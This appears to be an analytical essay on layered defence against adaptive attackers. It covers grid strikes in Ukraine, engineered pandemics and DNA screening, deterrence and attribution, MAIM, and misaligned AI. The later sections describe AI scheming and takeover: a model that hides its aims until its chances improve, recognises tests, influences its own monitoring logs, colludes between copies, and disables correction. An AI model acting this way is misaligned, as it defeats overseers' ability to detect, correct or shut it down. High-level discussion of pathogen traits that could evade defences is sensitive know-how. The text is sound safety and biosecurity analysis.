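Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system show how an opponent can undo or block repairs. The large-scale strikes began in October 2022, and Russia has often hit power plants and substations again after engineers repaired them. United Nations human rights monitors counted nine waves of coordinated attacks on the energy system between March and August 2024. In October 2025, Ukraine's energy ministry said that crews in the Chernihiv region could not start repairs because Russian drones kept circling over the damaged sites. Ukrainian officials also said that a second strike in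 Kharkiv in April 2024 killed three rescue workers who were responding to the first.

Faster repair helps more against an attacker who strikes repeatedly than against chance breakdowns. Suppose a substation takes six weeks to repair and breaks down by chance after an average of 52 weeks of service. It works 52 weeks out of every 58, or 90% of the time. If an attacker watches the repairs and strikes again one week after the power comes back, it works only one week in seven, or 14% of the time. Halving the repair time raises the share of time it works from 90% to 95% with chance breakdowns, and from 14% to 25% with repeated strikes. The attacker must also strike every four weeks instead of every seven, which uses up missiles faster.

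Spare transformers speed up repairs, but a single warehouse full of them is an attractive target. Spreading them over many sites makes them harder to destroy, unless the attacker obtains the list of where they are stored.

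## Engineered pandemics that could defeat detection, treatment and containment together

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide epidemic of a pathogen that somebody has deliberately designed or altered. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has ever caused one. A pathogen has the same properties at every layer of defence, so a single property could weaken several layers. Someone who attacks a bank, a power station or a computer network, by contrast, has to deal with each layer separately.

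### What each layer relies on

| Layer | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA | The order resembles something that screeners already know is dangerous |
| Surveillance | Infected people fall ill, see a doctor and look unusual enough to investigate |
| Diagnostic tests | The pathogen has the feature that the test detects |
| Vaccines and drugs | They work against this pathogen, and enough doses arrive in time |
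| Isolation and contact tracing | Health workers find infected people before they infect many others |

A natural pathogen that defeats these layers does so by chance, because evolution favours whatever spreads well now and can't select for resistance to a drug that nobody has used yet. If each of the five layers fails against one natural pathogen in ten, independently of the others, all five fail against one in 100,000. A designer who could choose a pathogen's properties freely would aim for one that defeats all five.

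The layers also depend on one another. Health authorities don't order tests, start work on a vaccine or isolate anyone until somebody recognises the outbreak, so a disease that goes unnoticed delays the last three layers together.

Governments have already tried to make diseases that doctors would struggle to treat. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists 11 countries that ran biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 1994. The Soviet programme, which lasted until 1992, developed agents that were more virulent, more resistant to treatment or harder to diagnose. This describes the programme as a whole and doesn't show that any one agent had all these properties. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten human existence.

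In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that pandemic weapons would be strategically useless to states because the weapons spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. But he adds that the Soviet programme shows states may pursue research on such weapons against their own interests.

### A fast pandemic and a slow one

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which a pandemic could cause societies to collapse. In the fast scenario, called Wildfire, the disease kills more than 20% of the people it infects, and each case infects more than 5.5 others if nobody takes precautions. Most people could stay at home, but only while others provided food, water, power and policing. If too many of those workers died or refused to work, people would have to go out for supplies and spread the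 disease further.

A fast pathogen could defeat vaccines without resisting them, by spreading widely before they are available. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it. The US government's goal is to have a vaccine widely available within 130 days.

The least certain step in this scenario is whether workers would risk their lives to keep working, which Gopal and colleagues treat as an open question. Many kept working during COVID-19, but that disease was far less deadly.

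In the slow scenario, called Stealth, an infection with few or no early symptoms spreads through most of humanity and causes severe harm years later. Doctors would have no unusual patients to report. Even if scientists found the pathogen early, they would have to persuade governments and the public to make sacrifices while nobody was ill. No known natural pathogen spreads this fast and does so much delayed harm. Gopal and colleagues think a highly competent adversary would want such a pathogen because it would be so hard to defend against.

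### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria would probably evade many immune defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The researchers can't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

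Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places from mirror organisms, but Adamala and colleagues think these measures are very unlikely to stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. Response and much of resilience could therefore fail together, so defence would depend mainly on prevention. The researchers recommend against creating mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, because laboratories have accidents and someone could later remove the safeguards.

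The group acknowledges that its analysis is uncertain. But most members were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate. They put the necessary technology at least a decade away, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could arrive within 10 to 30 years. Prevention has a better chance here than usual, because the work would be expensive and difficult, and scientists could get most of its benefits by other means. Even so, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than the wide agreement among scientists might suggest.

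### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for medical and scientific research. Screening software compares each order with known hazards, and staff can question the customer if it finds a match. Esvelt estimates that securely screening every DNA order in the world could reduce unauthorised access to dangerous agents more than a hundredfold.

A list of known hazards, like a fixed test of an AI safeguard, may not cover what an opponent tries next. Publishing a new hazard so that screeners can look for it also tells attackers about it. Esvelt therefore suggests that scientists report new hazards privately to the people who run the screening, who would add them to the list among plausible decoys. Esvelt co-founded an organisation that develops such a system.

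*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well screening copes with AI tools that design proteins. The researchers generated about 76,000 altered designs for 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. After repairs, it missed about 3%.

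The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would still have been harmful. The 3% figure may therefore overstate the danger. It may also understate the danger, because an opponent who knew which harmful designs the software missed would have no reason to use any others.

The repair took ten months. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that the team worked discreetly with DNA companies and distributed the fix around the world before publishing. This is a good model for repairing a layer because attackers heard of the weakness only after the companies had the fix, though it also worked because the defenders found the weakness first.

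Few real adversaries have tested screening. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Companies can count only the attempts they recognise, but biological attacks are so rare that a large number of hidden attempts seems unlikely. Screening was not compulsory in the United States in early 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, although two senators had introduced a bill to require it.

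### How much AI helps novices and experts

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through tasks modelled on those needed to produce a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

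The group with AI got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't measure the effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The models frequently gave wrong advice in one task, which required participants to choose materials and a method before starting work at the bench. The trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which initially seemed to show that practical skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked.

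That raises the success rate in the laboratory from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). The second figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with the strongest models now.

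AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer. In tests by Google and Anthropic, newer models generally made experts faster but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with its Claude chatbot. The users were scientists, according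 to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

Better tools would let novices make more attempts, but most would probably be crude, and ordinary screening and policing are reasonably good at stopping crude attempts. An expert with better tools might make only one attempt but design it to get past several layers of defence. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction, in which defenders may be able to deny information and materials to lone attackers but mostly can't deny them to states.

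### The sceptical case

A designer may be unable to combine every dangerous trait in one pathogen. Virulence and transmission often trade off, for example because people who are very ill meet fewer others. Even if a designer overcame this trade-off, evolution after release might favour milder strains. To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and keep ahead of every countermeasure.

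Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept these points but reply that nature has already produced each of the worst properties separately. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and the 1918 flu reached nearly every human community. They also cite Native American peoples who lost 86% to 98% of their population after European diseases arrived, often several at once. These examples are stronger evidence for the possibility of catastrophe than of extinction, since some people survived each time.

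An attacker would also find it very hard to know whether a pathogen would work as designed. Laboratory experiments can measure some properties, but only an outbreak would show how a new pathogen spreads among millions of people. The attacker therefore can't test the whole defence repeatedly and improve after each failure, as a hacker can. Testing a slow pathogen's delayed effects in people could take years. States with large laboratories can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

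Lack of practical skill is another obstacle, and Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never overcame it despite having money and several years. Esvelt forecast in 2022 that, if current trends continued, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause a pandemic single-handedly within a decade. His forecast depends on published instructions largely replacing skill learned at the bench. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, similarly warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Their argument applies better to simple attacks than to a pathogen designed to defeat several layers of defence, which would demand much more skill.

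The historical record also gives some reassurance. One review that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet almost none of the many people with relevant training attack anyone. However, past attackers lacked today's tools. Deaths from terrorism and war are also concentrated in a few extreme events, so a long run of small incidents is weak evidence about how bad the largest could be.

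Nobody has a reliable estimate of the overall risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried several methods:

| Method | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 2% by 2100 |
| Pandemics from research on dangerous pathogens | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year |
| Extrapolation from past terrorism | 0.00014% a year |
| Extrapolation from past wars | 0.00005% a year |

Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the survey figure is about 0.02% a year, more than 10,000 times the lowest estimate. The survey reflects the opinions of people who chose to attend a conference on global catastrophes. The research estimate depends on a guess that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. The terrorism estimate extends a pattern seen in attacks with at most a few thousand casualties to an attack that kills five billion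 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all the figures as rough guesses and argue that even the low ones justify spending on prevention, but that argument relies heavily on counting the lives of future generations.

### Defences that don't need to recognise the pathogen

A generic defence works against a whole class of threats and doesn't depend on recognising the particular one. A simple model of an epidemic shows why this matters. Let R0 be the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If one measure prevents a share a of transmission and another prevents a share b of what remains, each case infects on average

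R = R0 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The epidemic shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose R0 is 4, respirators and cleaner air prevent 60% of transmission, and testing and isolation prevent half of the rest. Then R is 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The table shows ten rounds of infection, starting with 1,000 cases.

| Situation | R | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures work as planned | 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | About 110 |
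| Testing and isolation prevent only 10% | 4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.44 | About 38,000 |
| As above, but respirators and cleaner air prevent 80% | 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 | About 40 |
| Both measures work as planned, but R0 is 6 | 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 | About 6,200 |

An opponent can influence R0 by choosing a more contagious pathogen, and b by choosing one that health workers find hard to detect. The opponent has less control over a, because a good filter removes airborne particles whatever they contain. But filters do little against a disease that doesn't spread through the air, and an opponent could lower a indirectly by spreading rumours that respirators don't work.

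Ordinary masks may not be enough in the fast scenario. Gopal and colleagues report that N95 masks blocked 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. Breathing only air passed through a high-grade HEPA filter reduces the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold. Powered respirators can supply such air, but current models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable.

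Not everyone would need a respirator immediately. Esvelt estimates that about 10% of Americans do the work that must continue, including health care. Gopal and colleagues set a target price of about $200 for a better respirator. At that price, equipping these workers would cost roughly $7 billion. The respirators would have to be stored locally before the outbreak, because a fast pandemic could stop international trade.

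Esvelt proposes looking for slow pandemics by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft, then checking for any sequence that becomes steadily more common. This can detect a new pathogen that tests for particular pathogens would miss, because anything that causes a pandemic has to multiply. In 2022, he estimated that a system covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global one only tens of millions.

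Early detection mainly gives defenders more time. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak when one person in 100,000 is infected instead of one in 1,000 adds almost seven weeks. Rising infections don't show whether a disease is dangerous, so governments would still have to decide whether to act. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting trusted scientists and doctors in advance to judge such warnings within days.

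Better ventilation and germicidal light could slow a pandemic before anybody detects it, and would protect people who don't believe the warnings. Esvelt favours ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. Early safety results were good, but in 2022 one of the main international bodies still had too few studies to raise its exposure limits.

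Common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, so employers might install such lights to reduce sick leave. The lights would also give a country some protection against an engineered pandemic, even if its government never planned for one.

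## Deterrence and attribution as a layer that works only on agents

Germicidal light works equally well against a natural virus and an engineered one. Threats have no effect on either virus, but they may stop someone from releasing the engineered one. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, so it works only on an opponent who can change plans.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, as a reinforced cockpit door does. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards, such as prison. A checkpoint does both, since a screener who finds a weapon can also call the police. Punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker confidently enough to act.

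An attacker who weighs gains against losses will attack if

s × B > K + a × P

where

- s is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- B is the benefit of success to the attacker;
- K is the cost of carrying out the attack;
- a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker;
- P is the penalty that follows.

Suppose an attack has a 0.3 chance of success (s), and success is worth 100 to the attacker (B). The attacker loses 10 by mounting the attack (K) and has a 0.5 chance (a) of being identified and suffering a penalty worth 60 (P). The attacker then expects to gain 30 and lose 40, so holds back. If a falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only 22 and the attacker goes ahead. The attack becomes worthwhile once a drops below one in three.

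The defender could then add a layer that cuts s from 0.3 to 0.2. This would prevent a third of the successful attacks by an opponent who attacks regardless, but it prevents all of them by this attacker, because the expected gain is now 20 and attacking no longer pays. A small loss of protection can undo the whole effect just as suddenly. With many attackers the change would be more gradual, since each has a different threshold.

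All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates. Keeping a layer secret therefore protects it against probing but prevents it from discouraging attacks, though it can still stop them.

### When several suspects could be guilty

A victim who is unsure who attacked may be afraid to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. The defender's evidence is imperfect, so it may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. Because punishing an innocent party leaves the defender worse off, it retaliates only when it is confident enough.

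A defender's chance of identifying an attacker depends partly on who else might have carried out the attack. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others can attack at less risk. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses for a cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a believable culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

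Baliga and colleagues also show that better detection can weaken deterrence. In one invented example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

| | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, old detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, better detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
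| Saudi attack, either way | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old detection, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

With better detection, Iran notices Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. At the old attack rates, only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi would now be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. As a result, Iran can be only 62% confident that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, so it stops retaliating for those too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

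Seeking more certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of its attacks. When an apparent attack lacks the code, American officials are more inclined to think it a false alarm, so they retaliate less often. In this example, the probability that North Korea attacks rises from one in four to one in three.

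These examples prove that better evidence can backfire, but not that it often does. They also assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms or catching more attacks without mistaking one culprit for another, always help in the model. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more often than it would later want to, though not necessarily when the evidence is ambiguous. The model ends with the retaliation, so it can't show whether the accused state would strike back.

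### How often investigators find the culprit

A state might hope to avoid blame by giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013) report in *The Sham of All Fears* that investigators identified the perpetrators of about three-quarters of terrorist attacks that killed 100 people or more. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally, investigators succeeded in 36 of 37 cases.

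The attribution rate for all terrorist attacks is much lower than for massacres, at 40% to 45%, according to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*. Lieber and Press explain the difference by the effort that governments make after a massacre. Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies more than laboratory analysis of bomb material. It also warns that officials who play down their ability to trace an attack may encourage one, because a would-be sponsor acts on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

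Investigators would still have to trace the terrorists to the state that armed them. Lieber and Press expect this to be easy because a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

This is fairly strong evidence that a government couldn't count on staying anonymous, but the 97% figure comes from only 37 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. Terrorists also often want credit for conventional attacks, whereas a state using a proxy would want the group to keep quiet. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) had earlier called the prospects for deterring anonymous nuclear attacks uncertain.

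Leah adds that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan, rather than a government. A government could also falsely claim that an individual had supplied it. When a reader raised a similar possibility, Press replied that a leader would have to be too cautious to launch the weapon directly, yet willing to bet the country on its enemies' mercy. That is a good answer about deliberate transfers, but it doesn't cover a commander who steals a bomb while a regime is collapsing, which Press acknowledged as a separate danger.

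Biological attacks are harder to trace this way. Far more laboratories can work with pathogens than can make bomb-grade uranium, and an outbreak may not look like an attack. The 2001 anthrax letters were obviously an attack, but the investigation still took years.

### Tracing engineered DNA

Genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that their training, habits and resources influence which one they choose. These choices form a kind of signature. A computer model published in 2018 identified the laboratory behind a piece of engineered DNA 48% of the time, and *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* reported 70% accuracy in 2020.

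A public competition later that year produced still better results. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how 299 teams tried to match plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes, to the laboratories that made them. The teams trained models on about 63,000 labelled examples, then predicted the origin of 11,351 others, choosing among 1,313 laboratories and a single category for all smaller laboratories.

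| Model | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine-learning model before the competition | 70% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinning models combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The combined model would be useful for ruling suspects out. A list of its 177 highest-ranked categories included the right one at least 99% of the time, so investigators could set aside more than 1,100 others with some confidence. The model would be a poor basis for retaliation on its own. Three of the four prizewinning models were also poorly calibrated, with stated confidence differing from accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

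Crook and colleagues call their data a highly simplified version of the real problem. The plasmids came from a public collection where scientists openly deposit their work. A secret weapons laboratory or a first-time attacker may have no work in such a collection for a model to learn from.

Nobody in the competition was trying to hide, either, so the 81.9% is another result from a fixed test. An adaptive attacker might shift the blame to another laboratory by copying its published designs. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate someone who is already aggressive and easy to identify, so a laboratory with a bad reputation and a distinctive style would make a good scapegoat.

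### Attackers who don't fear punishment

Someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about a later penalty. If P is zero, the attacker in the first example goes ahead whenever s is above 0.1, however good attribution is. An attacker who values success a hundred times as much would go ahead whenever s is above 0.001. Few defences keep s that low, so the defender would have to rely on making the attack fail rather than discouraging it.

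People who want everyone dead, whom the philosopher Émile Torres calls omnicidal agents, are even harder to deter. Retaliation that killed many people would further their aim, so a threat to destroy their country, which might restrain an ordinary government, could make the attack more attractive to them.

But people willing to die often depend on others who want to live. The September 11 hijackers could no longer be punished once they had boarded, but their financiers, trainers and hosts could be. Even a doomsday cult may fear being caught too early, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it expected a police raid. A lone expert with a private laboratory would have fewer accomplices for a government to threaten.

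### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments have more to lose than terrorists, and some researchers think threats could keep them from racing to build dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed about to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

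The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. This is mostly deterrence by denial, because a state has little reason to start a project that its rivals will wreck. It is also partly deterrence by punishment, since each step brings war closer. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect threats to be enough against terrorists, and want to limit what such groups can do with AI.

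The name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but the timing is different. In a nuclear standoff, the victim can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, victory must be worth more than 1,020 if π is 0.5, and more than 9,100 if π is 0.1. That is why forces able to survive a first strike discourage one.

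In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental tasks, rivals have no second strike. If the leader's AI works as intended, the leader dominates and nobody can retaliate. If the leader loses control of it, everyone suffers. MAIM avoids this problem by having rivals act before the AI is finished, which requires them to know when to act.

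Most critics doubt that states would know how far their rivals' AI had advanced. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress. A state could therefore miss its chance to stop a rival, or act on a false alarm and risk starting a needless war.

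*Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also mentions the difficulty of attribution. Better computer security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

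*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. It argues that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to build a stable arrangement around the threat. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but being determined to act doesn't help a state recognise when to do so.

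Other proposals depend less on spotting that moment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends deterring conflict over AI through resilience. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. If a country can withstand an attack, its rivals gain less by attacking, which lowers B.

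There may also be less of a race to deter than American politicians suggest. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In their view, a badly judged threat meant to deter a race could help to start one, so they want the United States to avoid provoking China.

### Deterring or paying a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might be dangerous even if every government showed restraint. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a powerful rogue AI would have different motives from human opponents and might be impossible to deter or threaten.

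A developer can punish an AI by shutting it down or retraining it, but an AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months may have little to lose. It could also place enormous value on escaping control. Either would make the punishment small compared with the benefit.

Denial is more promising, because an AI that plans ahead has a reason to avoid plans that will fail. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines such an AI in 2028. It finds several security holes in its data centre but never tries to take over, because no plan seems worth the risk of being caught. A deterred AI can look just like a trustworthy one until its chances improve, so the developers learn nothing from this restraint, and the more capable model they deploy later that year eventually takes over.

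Redwood Research proposes paying early misaligned AIs to cooperate. In return, an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. Because an AI can't enforce a contract in court, developers would give the money to a foundation that served the AI's interests within legal and safety limits.

A simple calculation shows why such an offer might appeal only to weaker AIs. Suppose that taking over is worth 100 to the AI, that it loses nothing if it fails, and that it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers will keep their promise.

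| Chance of taking over | Expected value of trying | Smallest promise worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |

At 50%, the developers would have to promise the AI as much as it could get by taking over. Some AIs might settle for less, for example if they had a modest goal and little use for further resources. Better safeguards would also reduce how much the developers would have to promise, by lowering the AI's chance of success.

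Trust may be the hardest part of making deals with AIs. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it may struggle to tell a real offer from a test. Developers also have reason to doubt a confession, because a harmless AI might claim to be misaligned to get a reward. Redwood Research would pay only AIs that really were scheming and able to help. Confirming this may require tools that don't exist yet, so Redwood suggests holding most of the money until they do.

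According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal would involve and whether the idea is worth considering. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Paying an AI to report security holes would fit, because engineers can check whether a hole is real without knowing why the AI reported it.

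## Why a misaligned AI would differ from a human attacker

Human attackers have to break into a site or get a job there, whereas developers would build, train and install a misaligned AI themselves, probably without realising it was misaligned. The argument that such an AI would become an opponent has four steps, most of which MIRI's *The Problem* defends at length.

1. Training gives the AI aims that its developers did not intend. This requires training to shape what the AI does without settling what it is trying to achieve. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that now leads them to junk food.
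2. The AI is aware of its situation. It must know enough about its training and testing to work out which behaviour would make people retrain it or shut it down.
3. The AI can plan. It must pursue an aim over a long period and find another way when something blocks it, as the chess program Stockfish does on the board.
4. The AI has access to the defences. It must be able to run code, use networks or influence people. MIRI expects developers to allow this, because an AI cut off from the world would be useless to them.

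MIRI adds that almost any long-term aim is easier with more resources and without interference, so the AI need not hate anybody. The first step is probably the most open to dispute. Even if training produces unintended aims, they may be modest, and an AI that only wants to finish today's task has little use for a plan that takes years. The other three become more likely as companies build AI to do long tasks alone.

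The four steps produce an adaptive adversary with an insider's position. To cause a catastrophe, the AI must also defeat the remaining defences. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. Each of the five steps would need a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it, to produce that figure. MIRI could reply that companies will build many systems, and one dangerous system is enough. But having many systems also gives defenders more chances to catch a dangerous one before it is strong enough to win.

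### Prevention, response and resilience

Developers try to prevent misalignment by training an AI to behave well and then testing whether it does. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned, and their test catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it as a test. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a misaligned model would always recognise the test and pass it, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the developers run. MIRI also warns that if developers reject models with dangerous patterns of thought during training, they may only make those patterns harder to find.

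In other ways, developers are better placed than an employer vetting a guard. They can put the same model through thousands of situations, reset it each time and examine parts of its internal workings. These advantages are large, but they become much smaller if the model can tell a test from real work.

Defenders may find it harder to respond to a misaligned AI because it could act faster than they can. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems think very quickly and are very numerous. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, the AI could do about 69 days' worth of thinking while an official took ten minutes to approve a response. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would not speed up as much, so the AI's advantage would probably be greatest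 in attacks carried out entirely on computers.

The alarm may also be less reliable. A bank robber doesn't maintain the bank's alarm system, but an AI that works as a programmer may help to write or run the software that records its own actions. Defenders then can't treat those records as independent evidence.

The two-person rule adds little when one copy of a model checks another. Copies have the same training, so the chance that both have a dangerous aim is close to the chance that one does, and a plotting copy may not need to recruit its partner. But this similarity can also help defenders, because engineers who catch one copy plotting have good reason to suspend all of them, whereas police who arrest one terrorist may learn nothing about the rest of the group.

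The threat a misaligned AI poses to resilience is a case of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call agency risk. Most human attackers need some kind of working society afterwards, if only for food and medicine. An AI needs neither, and it may have a reason to prevent recovery, because survivors could shut it down. MIRI notes that survivors could also build a second superintelligence with different aims. An AI would still need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now supply. Until it could replace those people, destroying society would cut off its own supplies, which gives defenders some protection.

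Developers who discover that an AI has a bad aim may hope to correct it with further training. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a similar hope failed with NASA's Viking 1 lander. NASA designed the lander to accept software updates from Earth while it was on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the ageing battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates and NASA lost it for good. An AI that wanted to keep its aims would have a reason to disable the means of correction deliberately.

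### Safety methods that fail in the same conditions

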